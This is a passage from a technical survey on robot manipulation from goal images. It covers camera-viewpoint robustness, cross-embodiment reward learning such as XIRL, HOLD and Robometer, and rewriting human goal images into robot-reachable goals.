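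The same study compared keeping all the patches with compressing them into one vector. Compression lowered the cabinet score from 69.1 to between 55 and 60 with a fixed camera, and from 64.4 to about 34 with randomly placed cameras. Encoders that produce a single vector, such as the pouring network with its 32 numbers, may therefore lose more performance when the camera moves, although the study tested policies, not latent distances.

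Both approaches require measuring the live camera's position. Tu and colleagues avoid this by training their policy to locate the gripper and objects. The policy needs their true positions during training but only ordinary images afterwards. In simulation, this extra training raised success at new viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4%. *PAIR* (2026) combines supplied geometry with training for invariance. Its encoder receives the camera's rays and learns to give one robot configuration the same embedding from every view.

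### Rebuilding the training view

If a policy works only from the camera position it was trained with, another option is to change its input images and leave the policy as it is. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) converts each live image from the moved camera into an estimate of what the training camera would have shown. The method needs one earlier picture from the training camera, that camera's position relative to the robot, and a geometric model of the robot, but not the moved camera's position.

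VGGT, a publicly available network, uses the two pictures to estimate the moved camera's position and the distance to each pixel. The system places the pixels in 3D, projects them into the training camera's view, and fills the gaps from the earlier picture. The arm comes out torn and scattered because it is thin, shiny and moving, so the system uses the robot's known joint angles to draw it in the right place.

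The table gives success rates for four policies that follow written instructions. The first three columns of results cover 408 simulated camera changes in one group of tasks, and the last two cover all 1,599.

| Policy | Uncorrected | Scene rebuilt, arm not redrawn | Scene rebuilt, arm redrawn | All changes, uncorrected | All changes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 79.7% | 72.8% | 91.4% | 62.5% | 77.6% |
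| π0.5 | 84.3% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 76.5% | 95.1% |
| π0 | 65.2% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 68.0% | 91.2% |
| OpenVLA | 8.1% | 22.3% | 39.2% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

For two of the four policies, a badly drawn arm gave worse results than no correction. The correction also hurts performance when the camera has hardly moved. At the mildest level of change, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 93.5% to 87.4%. The policies' first planned movements were off by only 1 to 4 degrees in direction but by 17% to 28% in length, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's actions were rotated.

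All of these experiments took place in simulation, and Lyu and colleagues list as unsolved problems the differences between the drawn and the real arm, and objects in front of the arm. The policies also had an undisturbed wrist camera, which makes their uncorrected scores hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues tested a different policy on tasks with a moved external camera. It succeeded 80.5% of the time, 66.6% with that camera blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. A high score may therefore mean that the policy barely uses the external camera.

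### Making more training views

The opposite strategy is to show the policy many viewpoints during training. Real cameras are expensive, so in *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) record each demonstration with five of them and reconstruct every moment as a cloud of small coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians. They can draw the cloud from any angle, and they pair each image with the action the robot took at that moment. From 70 demonstrations per task, they produce 7,000 training episodes with virtual cameras spread around the front of the table.

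On four tasks with a real SO-101 arm, a policy trained on the original views succeeded in 65.3% of trials from its usual viewpoint and 7.5% from random ones. Adding the new training views raised success from random viewpoints to 40.5%, while an earlier method that generates new views from a single image left it at 7.5%. The generated images sometimes removed the cube or added a second one but kept the original action, so the policy learned to associate actions with the wrong scenes.

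Gottam and colleagues also trained a policy directly on images from all five real cameras to test whether the generated views helped. On a pick-and-place task seen from random viewpoints, this policy succeeded in 24 of 100 trials, compared with 6 for a policy trained on one camera and 40 for one trained on the generated views. All the virtual cameras were in front of the robot and within the area covered by the five real ones, so a live camera behind the robot would provide a view unlike those used in training.

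### A goal photographed from elsewhere

All of these view-robust policies follow a written instruction or perform a single task they were trained on. They handle a change in the live camera's position, but none of them takes a goal image as input. Of the methods in this section, only the time-contrastive network was used on a real robot arm with a goal from a different camera.

Some of these methods could be adapted to a user's photograph. A ray map could accompany the photograph as well as the live image, if someone worked out the phone's position relative to the robot. But a patch-by-patch latent distance would still compare the top-left patch of one image with the top-left patch of the other, even when they show different places. The robot-relative positions of Nakura and colleagues are more promising because they would let a planner compare patches that show the same place on the table,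 though the photograph would then need depth as well.

The reprojection that Lyu and colleagues apply to live images could also turn the user's photograph into the live camera's view. It would be harder than their own case. The object has moved between the two pictures, which can confuse the estimate of the camera's position, and no joint readings say how to redraw a human hand. The photograph may also show too little of the right surfaces. In their tests, pixels from the moved camera covered 88% of the rebuilt view for turns under 10 degrees but 59% for turns over 30 degrees, and a photograph from across the table involves a turn of 180. (A later section covers methods that rewrite the goal.)

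Generated training views could help more directly. If a program can draw the end of a demonstration from any angle, that drawing can serve as the goal and the ordinary camera images as the live input, so that a policy learns from pairs with $c_g \neq c$. Gottam and colleagues didn't try this. Cai and colleagues trained their Minecraft agent on such pairs without generating any views. The agent's camera moves as it walks, so they could use any frame that showed the target as the goal view for the whole episode. A fixed camera beside a robot arm records the table from only one angle, so the other view in each pair would have to come from another camera or from a reconstruction.

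## Measures of progress learned from videos of other bodies

An encoder that ignores the camera viewpoint can still distinguish a person's hand from a robot's gripper. To keep that difference from counting as error, a robot could measure how far along the task is instead of how closely its live image resembles the goal image. An embodiment-invariant encoder gives the same embedding to a cup halfway to its plate whether a hand or a gripper is carrying it. With such an encoder, the distance between the live and goal embeddings could fall to zero when the robot finishes the task, even if the goal image shows a person's hand.

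Learning such an embedding requires knowing which moments in different videos correspond. Time-contrastive networks were trained on videos of the same event from two cameras, so frames recorded at the same time matched. But when two bodies do a job separately and at different speeds, a frame's time in one video doesn't indicate which frame matches it in the other.

### Temporal cycle-consistency

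Zakka and colleagues find the matching frames without labels. Their system, XIRL, learns a reward from videos of several bodies doing the same task. They train its encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, a technique published in 2019 for aligning videos of the same action. The technique takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If the embedding captures the stages of the task, the last frame is the same as the starting frame.

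Let $V_i^t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of video $i$. Instead of choosing one frame from video $j$, the method takes a weighted average of all its frames, in which closer frames count for more:

$$\tilde{V} = \sum_k \alpha_k V_j^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^m \rVert^2}}$$

This average is called the soft nearest neighbour. It changes smoothly as the embeddings change, so training can adjust them gradually. The way back uses the same kind of weights, which now give the probability of returning to each frame $k$ of video $i$:

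$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde{V} - V_i^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert \tilde{V} - V_i^m \rVert^2}}$$

The expected end of the cycle is frame $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$, and the loss is $(\mu - t)^2$.

Suppose one video shows a hand putting a cup on a plate and another shows a gripper doing it. Each video has three frames, showing the cup on the table, in the air and on the plate. A half-trained encoder embeds each frame as a single number, giving 0, 3 and 6 for the hand and 0, 5 and 6 for the gripper. It puts the gripper's middle frame too close to the end.

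The cycle starts at the hand's middle frame, with the value 3. The squared distances to the gripper's frames are 9, 4 and 9, which give weights of 0.7%, 98.7% and 0.7%. The soft nearest neighbour is about 4.97. On the way back, the squared distances to the hand's frames are 24.7, 3.9 and 1.1, and the probabilities are 0%, 5.5% and 94.5%. The cycle began at frame 2 but returns to an expected frame of $2 \times 0.055 + 3 \times 0.945 = 2.945$, so the loss is 0.89. If training moves the gripper's middle frame from 5 to 3.5, the cycle returns to frame 2.00 and the loss falls almost to zero.

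The loss depends only on where the cycle ends, so it would also be close to zero if the gripper's frames had the values 6, 3 and 0, which would match the gripper's finished job with the hand's untouched cup. Visual similarity presumably prevents this. A cup on a plate looks much the same in both videos, so the encoder tends to give the two frames similar values anyway.

The loss doesn't force the encoder to discard information about the body either. Suppose the embedding has an extra number that is 0 in every hand frame and 5 in every gripper frame. This adds 25 to every squared distance between the two videos, and the 25 cancels out of both sets of weights. The mismatch does little harm later because it is constant, like the lamp in the earlier example. The loss can detect a more serious error, in which the body shifts the number that records progress.

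### From the embedding to a reward

XIRL doesn't use a goal image from the user. Its goal $g$ is the mean embedding of the final frames of all $N$ training videos:

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(v_i^{L_i}), \qquad r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, $v_i^{L_i}$ is the last frame of video $i$, and $r(s)$ is the reward for the live image $s$. Zakka and colleagues set the scale $\kappa$ to the average distance between the videos' first frames and the goal, which keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. Unlike the pouring arm, the robot doesn't have to keep pace with any video, so slow and fast bodies can use the same reward.

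The main tests were in a flat simulated world seen from above, where an agent had to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. The four agents were a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick, and a round body with two gripping arms. Zakka and colleagues collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from each agent by training it on the true reward. The demonstrations averaged 48 steps for the long stick, 60 for the medium one, 82 for the short one and 111 for the gripper. The long stick could push all the debris at once, while the short stick and the gripper often had to move one piece at a time.

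XIRL left out each body in turn, trained the encoder on the other three, and used the resulting reward to train the one left out. That body learned faster than with any of three other learned rewards, one of which came from a single-camera time-contrastive network. It also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, the fraction of debris in the zone. The true reward doesn't change while the agent is fetching a piece, whereas XIRL's reward rises along the way.

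This is good evidence for transfer to a new body, but in an easy setting. The camera never moved, and the debris and the zone looked the same whichever agent was sweeping. The policy received the positions of the agent and the debris as numbers, so only the reward depended on images.

In another test, the encoder learned only from real videos of people pushing a puck, and a simulated Sawyer arm then learned the same task from the encoder's reward. This is one of the few experiments in which the goal showed another body, since the goal embedding came entirely from pictures of people. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the task's own reward or with an earlier method that needs people to pair human and robot frames by hand. However, the results for the earlier method came from a different implementation of the learning algorithm. The policy again received the puck's position as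 numbers, and the people had filmed their videos to resemble the robot's scene. Zakka and colleagues didn't train a policy on a real robot.

### How long an expert would need

XIRL needs videos of the exact task and a new encoder for each new task. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) trained one model for many tasks on ordinary videos of people. Their method, HOLD, estimates roughly how long an expert would take to get from the situation in one image to that in another.

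The simpler of its two versions predicts the time directly. Any two frames of a video can serve as a training example, with the earlier one as the present and the later one as the goal. If they are $\delta$ frames apart, the network $d_\theta$ learns to output $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_t \sum_\delta \left( d_\theta(s_t^i, s_{t+\delta}^i) - \delta \right)^2$$

The other version is a single-camera time-contrastive network that uses the distance between embeddings. That distance is the same in both directions, which is wrong for many tasks. For example, knocking a cup over takes less time than standing it up again. The version that predicts time can represent this difference because it receives the images in order.

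Robots and people work at different speeds, but Alakuijala and colleagues argue that only the ranking of situations has to carry over. If a robot takes twice as long over everything, every estimate of the time left is half the true value, but the situation closest to the goal still has the lowest estimate. The ranking can change, though, when one step is much harder for the robot than for a person. A person can pick up a coin lying flat beside its slot and insert it in a second or two, but a gripper may not be able to pick it up at all.

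HOLD's training videos came from a public collection of about 220,000 clips, mostly filmed with handheld devices and lasting four seconds on average. None showed a robot. Even on other human clips, the version of HOLD that predicts time was wrong by about 1.5 seconds on average. The goal image came from the robot's own camera, so the experiments test whether knowledge from human videos transfers to a robot, but not whether the robot can follow a picture of a human.

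The reward subtracts $d(g, g)$, the predicted time from the goal image to itself:

$$r = -\frac{\max\left(0,\; d(s, g) - d(g, g)\right)}{T}$$

where $T$ sets the scale. The time from an image to itself ought to be zero, but many clips continue after the person has finished, so the network learns that some time can pass between two pictures of a finished job.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck 10 times faster when the reward from HOLD's embedding version was added to a signal for success, taking 80,000 steps instead of the 800,000 needed with the success signal alone. It learned to open a drawer at least 18 times faster, in 150,000 steps, while the success signal alone had not produced the same result after 2.75 million. The drawer task also needed an intermediate goal image. Any reward that changes gradually would probably provide some of the gain on the puck task, because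 even pixel distance helped the arm learn faster, though by much less than HOLD did.

Without the success signal, the arm moved its hand to the position shown in the goal image and ignored the puck. Planners that compare embeddings often do the same. In a human video, the hand's position strongly indicates how much time has passed, so a network trained to predict time is likely to rely on it. Training on videos of other bodies therefore doesn't by itself prevent the measure from depending mostly on the arm's position. However, HOLD did teach the arm to close a drawer without a success signal.

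VIP, by Ma and colleagues, and R3M, by Nair and colleagues, appeared in the same year. VIP also learned a reward for many tasks by a time-contrastive method. R3M is a general-purpose encoder, trained on 3,500 hours of first-person video with written descriptions, whose distances can serve as a reward. HOLD used 200 hours, but its embedding version worked better than R3M on both the puck and the drawer in the comparison by Alakuijala and colleagues.

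### When progress looks different

Cycle-consistency assumes that every video passes through the same recognisable stages. Zakka and colleagues expect at least some stages to be common to all bodies, but the loss covers every frame, including those with no counterpart in the other video, such as frames of a gripper with only some of the pens in the cup. If one of these frames doesn't return to its starting point after the cycle, the loss penalises the mismatch, even though the two bodies only did the job differently.

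Demonstrations can also end differently. Suppose a cup may go at either end of a shelf, and the two finished scenes have embeddings $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$. Their mean is $(4, 0)$, at a squared distance of 4 from each. An unfinished scene with embedding $(2.5, 0)$ is at a squared distance of only 2.25 from the mean, so it gets a higher reward than either finished scene. The sweeping task avoids this problem because every demonstration ends with all the debris in the same zone. Someone who wanted the cup at the left end could use the embedding of their own photograph as the goal, but the accidental details of a single picture would not be averaged out.

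An encoder trained only on successes must also score failures it has never seen. Zakka and colleagues tested this with 93 real videos in which people moved five pens into a mug and then into a glass with their hands, tongs, tweezers and other tools. The slowest tool took more than three times as long as a five-fingered hand. In one failed attempt, the person left the pens in the mug, and the final reward was about half that of a success. In another, the pens fell outside the glass and the reward was low. Both scores are sensible, but the first failure ends at a stage that every successful video also passes through. The test also did not involve new bodies, since the encoder had trained on all of these tools.

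Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested more severely the assumption that demonstrations succeed. They used the sweeping task again and made some demonstrations worse by adding random actions, so that the videos were split evenly by how many pieces ended in the zone. They trained XIRL on three of the bodies and tested it on the medium stick. It learned the task well from successful videos alone, but with the mixed set it couldn't get any piece close to the zone.

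The encoder seems to be the cause. Cycle-consistency matches the end of a failed video with the end of a successful one because both are last frames, which trains the encoder to represent the two scenes similarly. In a failed run that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the reward rose sharply at the end. The averaged goal wasn't the cause, because the researchers calculated it from known examples of the finished task.

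They then tried to repair this with feedback on the quality of the videos. In one method, a network learned a reward directly from 5,000 judgements of which of two videos was better. In another, they sorted the 600 training videos into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group, so that failures were matched with similar failures. Both methods recovered much of the lost performance, but neither matched XIRL trained only on successful videos. The network trained on judgements also led to a greedy strategy, in which the agent pushed as many pieces as it could in one sweep and gained little reward for going back for the last one. A third method, which learned an embedding from ranked sets of three videos, performed poorly.

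Although the paper is about human feedback, a program produced all these judgements from the true reward. Real people would make mistakes and might find it hard to compare a gripper's attempt with a stick's. The researchers also trained policies for only one left-out body, the medium stick, which is an easy case because it lies between two bodies that the encoder had seen.

### General-purpose reward models

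Newer reward models build on vision-language models, which have already learned from large collections of images and text. They usually receive a video of the attempt and a written instruction, and return a score. A written instruction doesn't show a body that could differ from the robot's, but the model still has to recognise progress made by a body it may never have seen.

Some systems use an existing model as it is. GVL shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. *TOPReward* (2026) argues that this also tests whether the model can follow instructions and write well-formed numbers, which has little to do with understanding the video. It instead measures progress by the probability the model assigns to the answer that the task is complete. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) is closer to using goal images, because its model can find the moment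 in a recorded demonstration that is most similar to the robot's situation and estimate progress from there. In the examples shown, filming the demonstration from another viewpoint made the estimates less certain but didn't ruin them.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of robot. The models rated each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The researchers' own model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically on robot data, had an error of 0.91.

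The averages don't show how much the errors vary between robots. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one set of Franka recordings and by 1.37 on recordings of a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The RoboReward model was off by 1.39 on a pair of xArm robots, even though its training data included that pair. We can't attribute these differences to the body alone, because the tasks, rooms and cameras also differed. The benchmark splits its training and test sets by task, not by robot, so it doesn't show how well the RoboReward models would do on a new body.

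Because most of the recordings showed successes, Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction it didn't fulfil or by cutting it off before the end. Without these examples in training, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. However, most of the test set contained failures made in the same way. On the part with naturally occurring failures, all from one type of robot, the error was almost the same with the artificial failures (0.81) as without them (0.80).

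In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected videos at three universities to test reward models on unfamiliar scenes, camera angles and bodies. The videos show six bodies, including human hands. Three of the six do not appear in the million videos used to train their own model, Robometer. The table gives two scores for some of the models.

| Model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
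|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboDopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

RoboDopamine normally receives a goal image as well as an instruction, but Liang and colleagues tested it without one, so its scores may be too low. The ranking score is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. All the scores are averages over familiar and unfamiliar bodies.

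Correlation with time is a weak test, because a measure that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same criticism of benchmarks that contain only successful demonstrations, and recommends including failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. Robometer's training shows how far the two scores can diverge.

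| Training of Robometer | Correlation with time | Ranking | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Also comparisons between videos, without failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Also failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column is the average difference in final score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first version labels each frame of a successful video with how much of the video has passed. The model learned to predict these labels almost perfectly, but gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. The comparisons in the second version include videos with a section played backwards, which look like a robot undoing its work. Adding real failures improved the ranking further, which fits Mattson and colleagues' finding that a model has to be trained on failures that are identified as failures.

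Liang and colleagues also describe cases in which RoboReward rewarded failed attempts. When a robot dropped a marker meant for a holder, Robometer's estimate fell sharply but RoboReward's stayed high. RoboReward also often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake. On one task, a Franka arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward's scores and to 85% with Robometer's. On a two-stage task, success did not improve with RoboReward but rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer. These findings come from a competing team, which used the smaller RoboReward model. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the larger model raised a WidowX arm's success rate from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another, compared with 75% and 90% when a person judged each attempt.

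Robometer's scores have also helped to train policies for an SO-101 arm, which is absent from Robometer's training data. The policies learned from a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. On each of two tasks, they succeeded about 2.4 times as often with Robometer's scores as with the better of two alternatives. But Robometer's ranking score fell to 0.44 on a separate collection of robot failures, and rose to 0.80 only after further training on that collection.

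It is also unclear how well a good score on recorded videos predicts later learning. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies it trained, across three simulated tasks. Mattson and colleagues found the opposite when they compared different methods. XIRL trained on mixed videos had a ranking score of 0.61, but the agent learned nothing useful from it, while the version with groups scored 0.52 and worked well. For HOLD, accuracy on human videos didn't predict which version would help a robot most. A policy learns by searching for whatever earns reward, so a few badly scored situations can ruin it while barely changing the average score over recorded attempts.

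*HELP* (2026) adds that current benchmarks don't test long tasks enough. Robometer uses only eight frames of a video, however long it is, and Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss important earlier events. It also can't measure contact forces or how secure a grasp is, so it may keep rewarding a robot whose grip is failing until the object visibly slips.

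## Rewriting the goal so that the robot can reach it

Robot-Aware Control changes how a planner measures distance to the goal by leaving the robot's pixels out of the comparison. Another approach keeps the distance measure but replaces the goal image $I_H(r_g, w_g, c_g)$ with a goal that preserves $w_g$, or the part of it that matters, and contains no body or viewpoint that the robot's own camera couldn't show. The new goal can be an edited picture, a list of object positions or a sentence.

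### Translating human pictures into robot pictures

*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) used videos of a person to teach a Sawyer arm to operate a coffee machine and take a cup out of a drawer. It turned video frames of the person into images of the robot with CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matched pairs.

One network, $G$, turns human images into robot images, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell translated images from real ones, and $G$ and $F$ learn to fool them. With that rule alone, $G$ could turn every human image into the same convincing picture of a robot. The training therefore also penalises any change that a round trip makes to a human image $x$ or a robot image $y$:

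$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - F(G(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert y - G(F(y)) \rVert_1\right]$$

This method assumes that every human image has exactly one robot counterpart. Hands and grippers don't fit that assumption well, because a person can bend a ring finger while the matching gripper pose stays the same. Smith and colleagues relied on human and robot images with similar body shapes and camera angles, so the method doesn't help with a photograph taken from across the table.

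The robot images were recorded while the robot moved randomly. Between recordings, people sometimes handed the robot a cup or opened the drawer, so the images included these scenes without any robot demonstrations.

The user picked the frames that showed each stage completed. For each stage, a classifier learned to distinguish the translated versions of those frames from other robot images, and a planner searched for actions that the classifier would score highly. When the score passed a threshold, a person confirmed or rejected the success with a key press. Each confirmed success added the robot's last image to the examples of success, so the examples gradually shifted from translated images towards ones the robot had produced. A planner with a single translated goal image wouldn't have this protection against a bad translation.

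The arm learned to make coffee from about three hours of practice and 30 human demonstrations, which took 20 minutes to record. Imitating the whole translated video worked poorly, which suggests that the end of each stage transferred to the robot better than the person's path.

### Erasing the arm and drawing the robot

More recent systems remove the person's arm from the picture and draw the robot from a geometric model, so the robot at least has the right shape. *Phantom* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) edits human videos in this way and trains policies on them without any robot data. Each frame goes through four steps.

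1. A network estimates the positions of 21 points on the hand. A single colour image gives poor absolute distances, so the system fits the estimated hand to readings from a depth camera.
2. The tips of the thumb and index finger determine the gripper's position and opening, much as they do for Pace and colleagues. The plane through the thumb and finger helps to set its orientation.
3. One network outlines the arm, and another fills that area with a guess at the background. This filling-in is called inpainting.
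4. A simulator draws the robot at the calculated pose, as the camera would see it. The depth readings determine which parts of the robot the objects should hide.

When the policy runs, the system also draws the virtual robot over the real one in the live images, so the robot looks the same as in training. The table gives success rates over 25 trials. The masking method covers the human arm instead of inpainting it, then draws the robot on top.

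| Task | Inpaint and draw | Mask and draw | Unedited video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a book in a container | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 72% | 52% | 0% |
| Tie a rope in a figure of eight | 64% | 60% | 0% |
| Turn a box onto another face | 72% | 76% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least one piece of trash | 80% | 75% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least five of six pieces | 40% | 68% | 0% |

Blacking out the arm and drawing a red line along it also gave 0% on every task. The robot's appearance evidently affected these policies a great deal. But they received no goal image, so the results don't measure how well an edited image would guide a planner. The camera viewpoint also had to be similar in training and use, and the people had to pinch objects between thumb and index finger.

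A planner could compare an edited goal image with live images that show the same drawn robot, but its world model would then have to predict drawn robots. To prevent slipping, Lepert and colleagues treated the smallest fifth of the fingertip distances in each video as a fully closed gripper. This correction would not work on a single photograph, which has no range of distances, so the drawn gripper may be slightly too open to hold anything.

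Systems from 2026 focus on where the hand meets the object. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) estimates depth after removing the hand, because a hand left in the image would wrongly hide parts of the drawn robot. *DexStitch* (2026) builds each frame in four layers: the background, the fingers behind the object, the object, and the rest of the robot. It copies the object from the original frame because inpainting distorts the area around the contact. It also assumes the thumb is in front of the object and the other fingers behind it, but a camera on the far side would often show the reverse. *HuRo* (2026) uses much the same erase-and-draw procedure to make training data for policies that follow written instructions.

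Replacing the person in a photograph with a robot leaves the viewpoint unchanged, so a picture taken from across the table still shows the scene from there. A prompt in *EgoMatrix* (2026) avoids this by starting from an image of the robot's workstation, which the image editor must change to show the robot performing the manipulation in a separate picture of a person. This handles the differences in both viewpoint and body, but the editor must then work out where things in one view belong in the other. *Planning with the Views* found that vision-language models were weakest at a similar ability.

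### A convincing picture of an impossible grasp

Suppose a person holds a mug 9 cm wide with the thumb and index finger on opposite sides. The robot's gripper opens to only 8 cm, so the system draws it fully open, with each of its fingers half a centimetre inside the mug. The depth step then correctly hides the overlapping parts, because they lie behind the mug's front surface. This removes the only visible sign that the gripper doesn't fit, so the image appears to show a firm grasp.

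Learned image editors can also produce poses that the robot's joints don't allow. The procedure in *Wh0* (2026) changes only the appearance of the hand and keeps its pose, position and scale, whether or not a robot hand could take that pose. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning human videos into robot videos, requires the generator to avoid floating objects, missing contact and warped robots. It also requires the same actions, contact timing and final state as in the human video, even when the robot has only a gripper with two rigid jaws. For some tasks, no video can meet all of these requirements.

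The method in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) is safer in one respect, because it calculates the robot's pose before drawing it, although this doesn't guarantee a secure grip. It fits the person's fingertip movements to a robot hand and calculates joint angles for the arm. Once the robot is drawn, a world model generates what happens to the objects.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *IM-ENGINE*, use edited pictures but test them physically before a robot acts on them. In one application, a simulator draws a mug beside a mug tree, and an image editor redraws the scene with the mug hanging on the tree. Another network estimates the depth of each pixel, but its scale can be wrong. The system corrects this using the tree, whose true depth $D_0$ is known from the simulator:

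$$(\alpha, \beta) = \arg\min_{\alpha, \beta} \sum_{u \in \Omega} \left(\alpha D_{\text{est}}(u) + \beta - D_0(u)\right)^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels where the tree is still visible, and $D_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated depth. The corrected depth and the known shape of the mug give the mug's position and orientation. The simulator then tries nearby poses under gravity and rejects those in which the mug collides with something or moves too far.

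Over eight tasks of this kind, the system produced a valid goal in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 11 of 40 for the best method without image editing. The 35 include a test tube placed upside down, so that figure is slightly too high. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to edits that showed an impossible arrangement or altered the supporting object. Altering the object can cause errors because the correction compares pixels at fixed positions. If the editor moves the tree, the correction may match the wall's depth to the tree's and put the mug in the wrong place.

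In the other application, grasping, the editor adds a human hand to a picture of an object, and the system transfers the hand's pose to a five-fingered robot hand. Without any physical correction, the transferred grasps lifted wine glasses in 81% of tests, paper cups in 57%, and the other three kinds of object in at least 94%. Some of the failures may come from errors in reading the hand's pose rather than from the pictures.

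A grasp passes physical testing if it is stable and roughly matches the intended contacts, so the corrected goal can be reachable but unsuited to the object's use. This was the most common fault in the final grasps. Only 71% of the grasps on spray bottles were suitable for spraying.

These checks also require the shapes of the objects and the position of the camera, which a user's photograph doesn't provide. The feasibility scores described earlier don't apply to still pictures.

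### Positions and motions of objects

A goal can also leave out the picture. If $p_i(w)$ is the present position of a point on an object and $q_i$ is where it should end up, a planner can minimise

$$C(w) = \sum_i \lVert p_i(w) - q_i \rVert_2^2$$

The formula doesn't contain $r$ or $c$, so it defines a goal under the effect reading. The pixel pairs in Finn and Levine's system were a two-dimensional version of such a goal. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* describes a later system, PointWorld, that plans towards three-dimensional target positions for selected points. Such planning requires a world model that predicts where each point will move.

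Somebody still has to obtain the $q_i$. If they come from a phone photograph, they are measured relative to the phone, and the system has to convert them to the robot's coordinates. If its estimate of the phone's direction is off by 5 degrees, a cup 1 metre from the phone will end up nearly 9 cm from the right place.

A video can also supply the object's path. Lepert and colleagues note that many such methods must identify the object and describe its motion as a rotation and a shift, which is difficult for cloth, grains or several objects at once. Tracking many points removes the need for a single rotation and shift. But when the points are on the person's body, the robot needs its own data to correct the movement, because it doesn't move like a person.

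Sometimes a single position is enough to specify the goal. In *AnySlot* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an image editor used a written instruction to draw a blue sphere in the robot's own camera image, at the slot where an object should go. The system used a depth camera to locate the sphere's centre in space, then drew the sphere at that point in the live images from two cameras. A policy learned to put the object there.

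In simulation, the robot succeeded in 76% to 100% of trials, depending on which of nine types of instruction it was given. When a person chose the slots, the range was 82% to 100%. Asking a vision-language model for a coordinate was less precise. On instructions about distances, GPT-5.2 chose a point in the correct slot 82% of the time but came within 2 cm of its centre only 40% of the time, compared with 98% for the drawn sphere. But the sphere couldn't show which way a mug's handle should point, because a sphere has no orientation.

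A latent planner needs a goal embedding rather than coordinates, so the point-cloud study trains a network $m$ to produce one. Each training example consists of two moments from the same recording, $k$ steps apart:

$$\min_m \; \mathbb{E}\, \lVert m(q_{t+k}, z_t) - z_{t+k} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $q_{t+k}$ contains the object's coordinates at the later moment, and $z_t$ and $z_{t+k}$ are the embeddings of the two scenes. During planning, the user supplies the target coordinates and the robot's sensor supplies the current scene.

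A cube's coordinates don't determine the embedding, because the arm could be anywhere. The current embedding provides most of the missing information, including the arm's present pose. Without it, the network can only predict an average over the arm poses in its training data, and that average may not match any real pose. The averaged goal for a cup at either end of a shelf had the same problem.

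The 10-point loss on the cube task, mentioned earlier, came from one planner, whose success rate fell from 82.4% to 72.0% of episodes. With a measured point cloud of the finished scene, the rate was 84.2%. Random actions succeeded in 46% of episodes, so the missing information removed more than a quarter of this planner's advantage over chance. The other three combinations of planner and network lost 1 to 7 points, which is close to the variation between test runs.

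The goal embedding still contains an arm, but now it is the robot's own, probably close to its present pose and measured by its own sensor. The planner will still try to match that pose, so the method doesn't remove the weight on the arm. Training also requires the objects' true positions, which are easy to get in simulation but harder to get in a kitchen.

### Goals stated in words

The sentence "put the cup on the plate" specifies part of $w_g$ but not $r_g$ or $c_g$, so the robot doesn't have to reproduce human fingers or a different camera viewpoint. But a sentence is hard to compare with predicted images.

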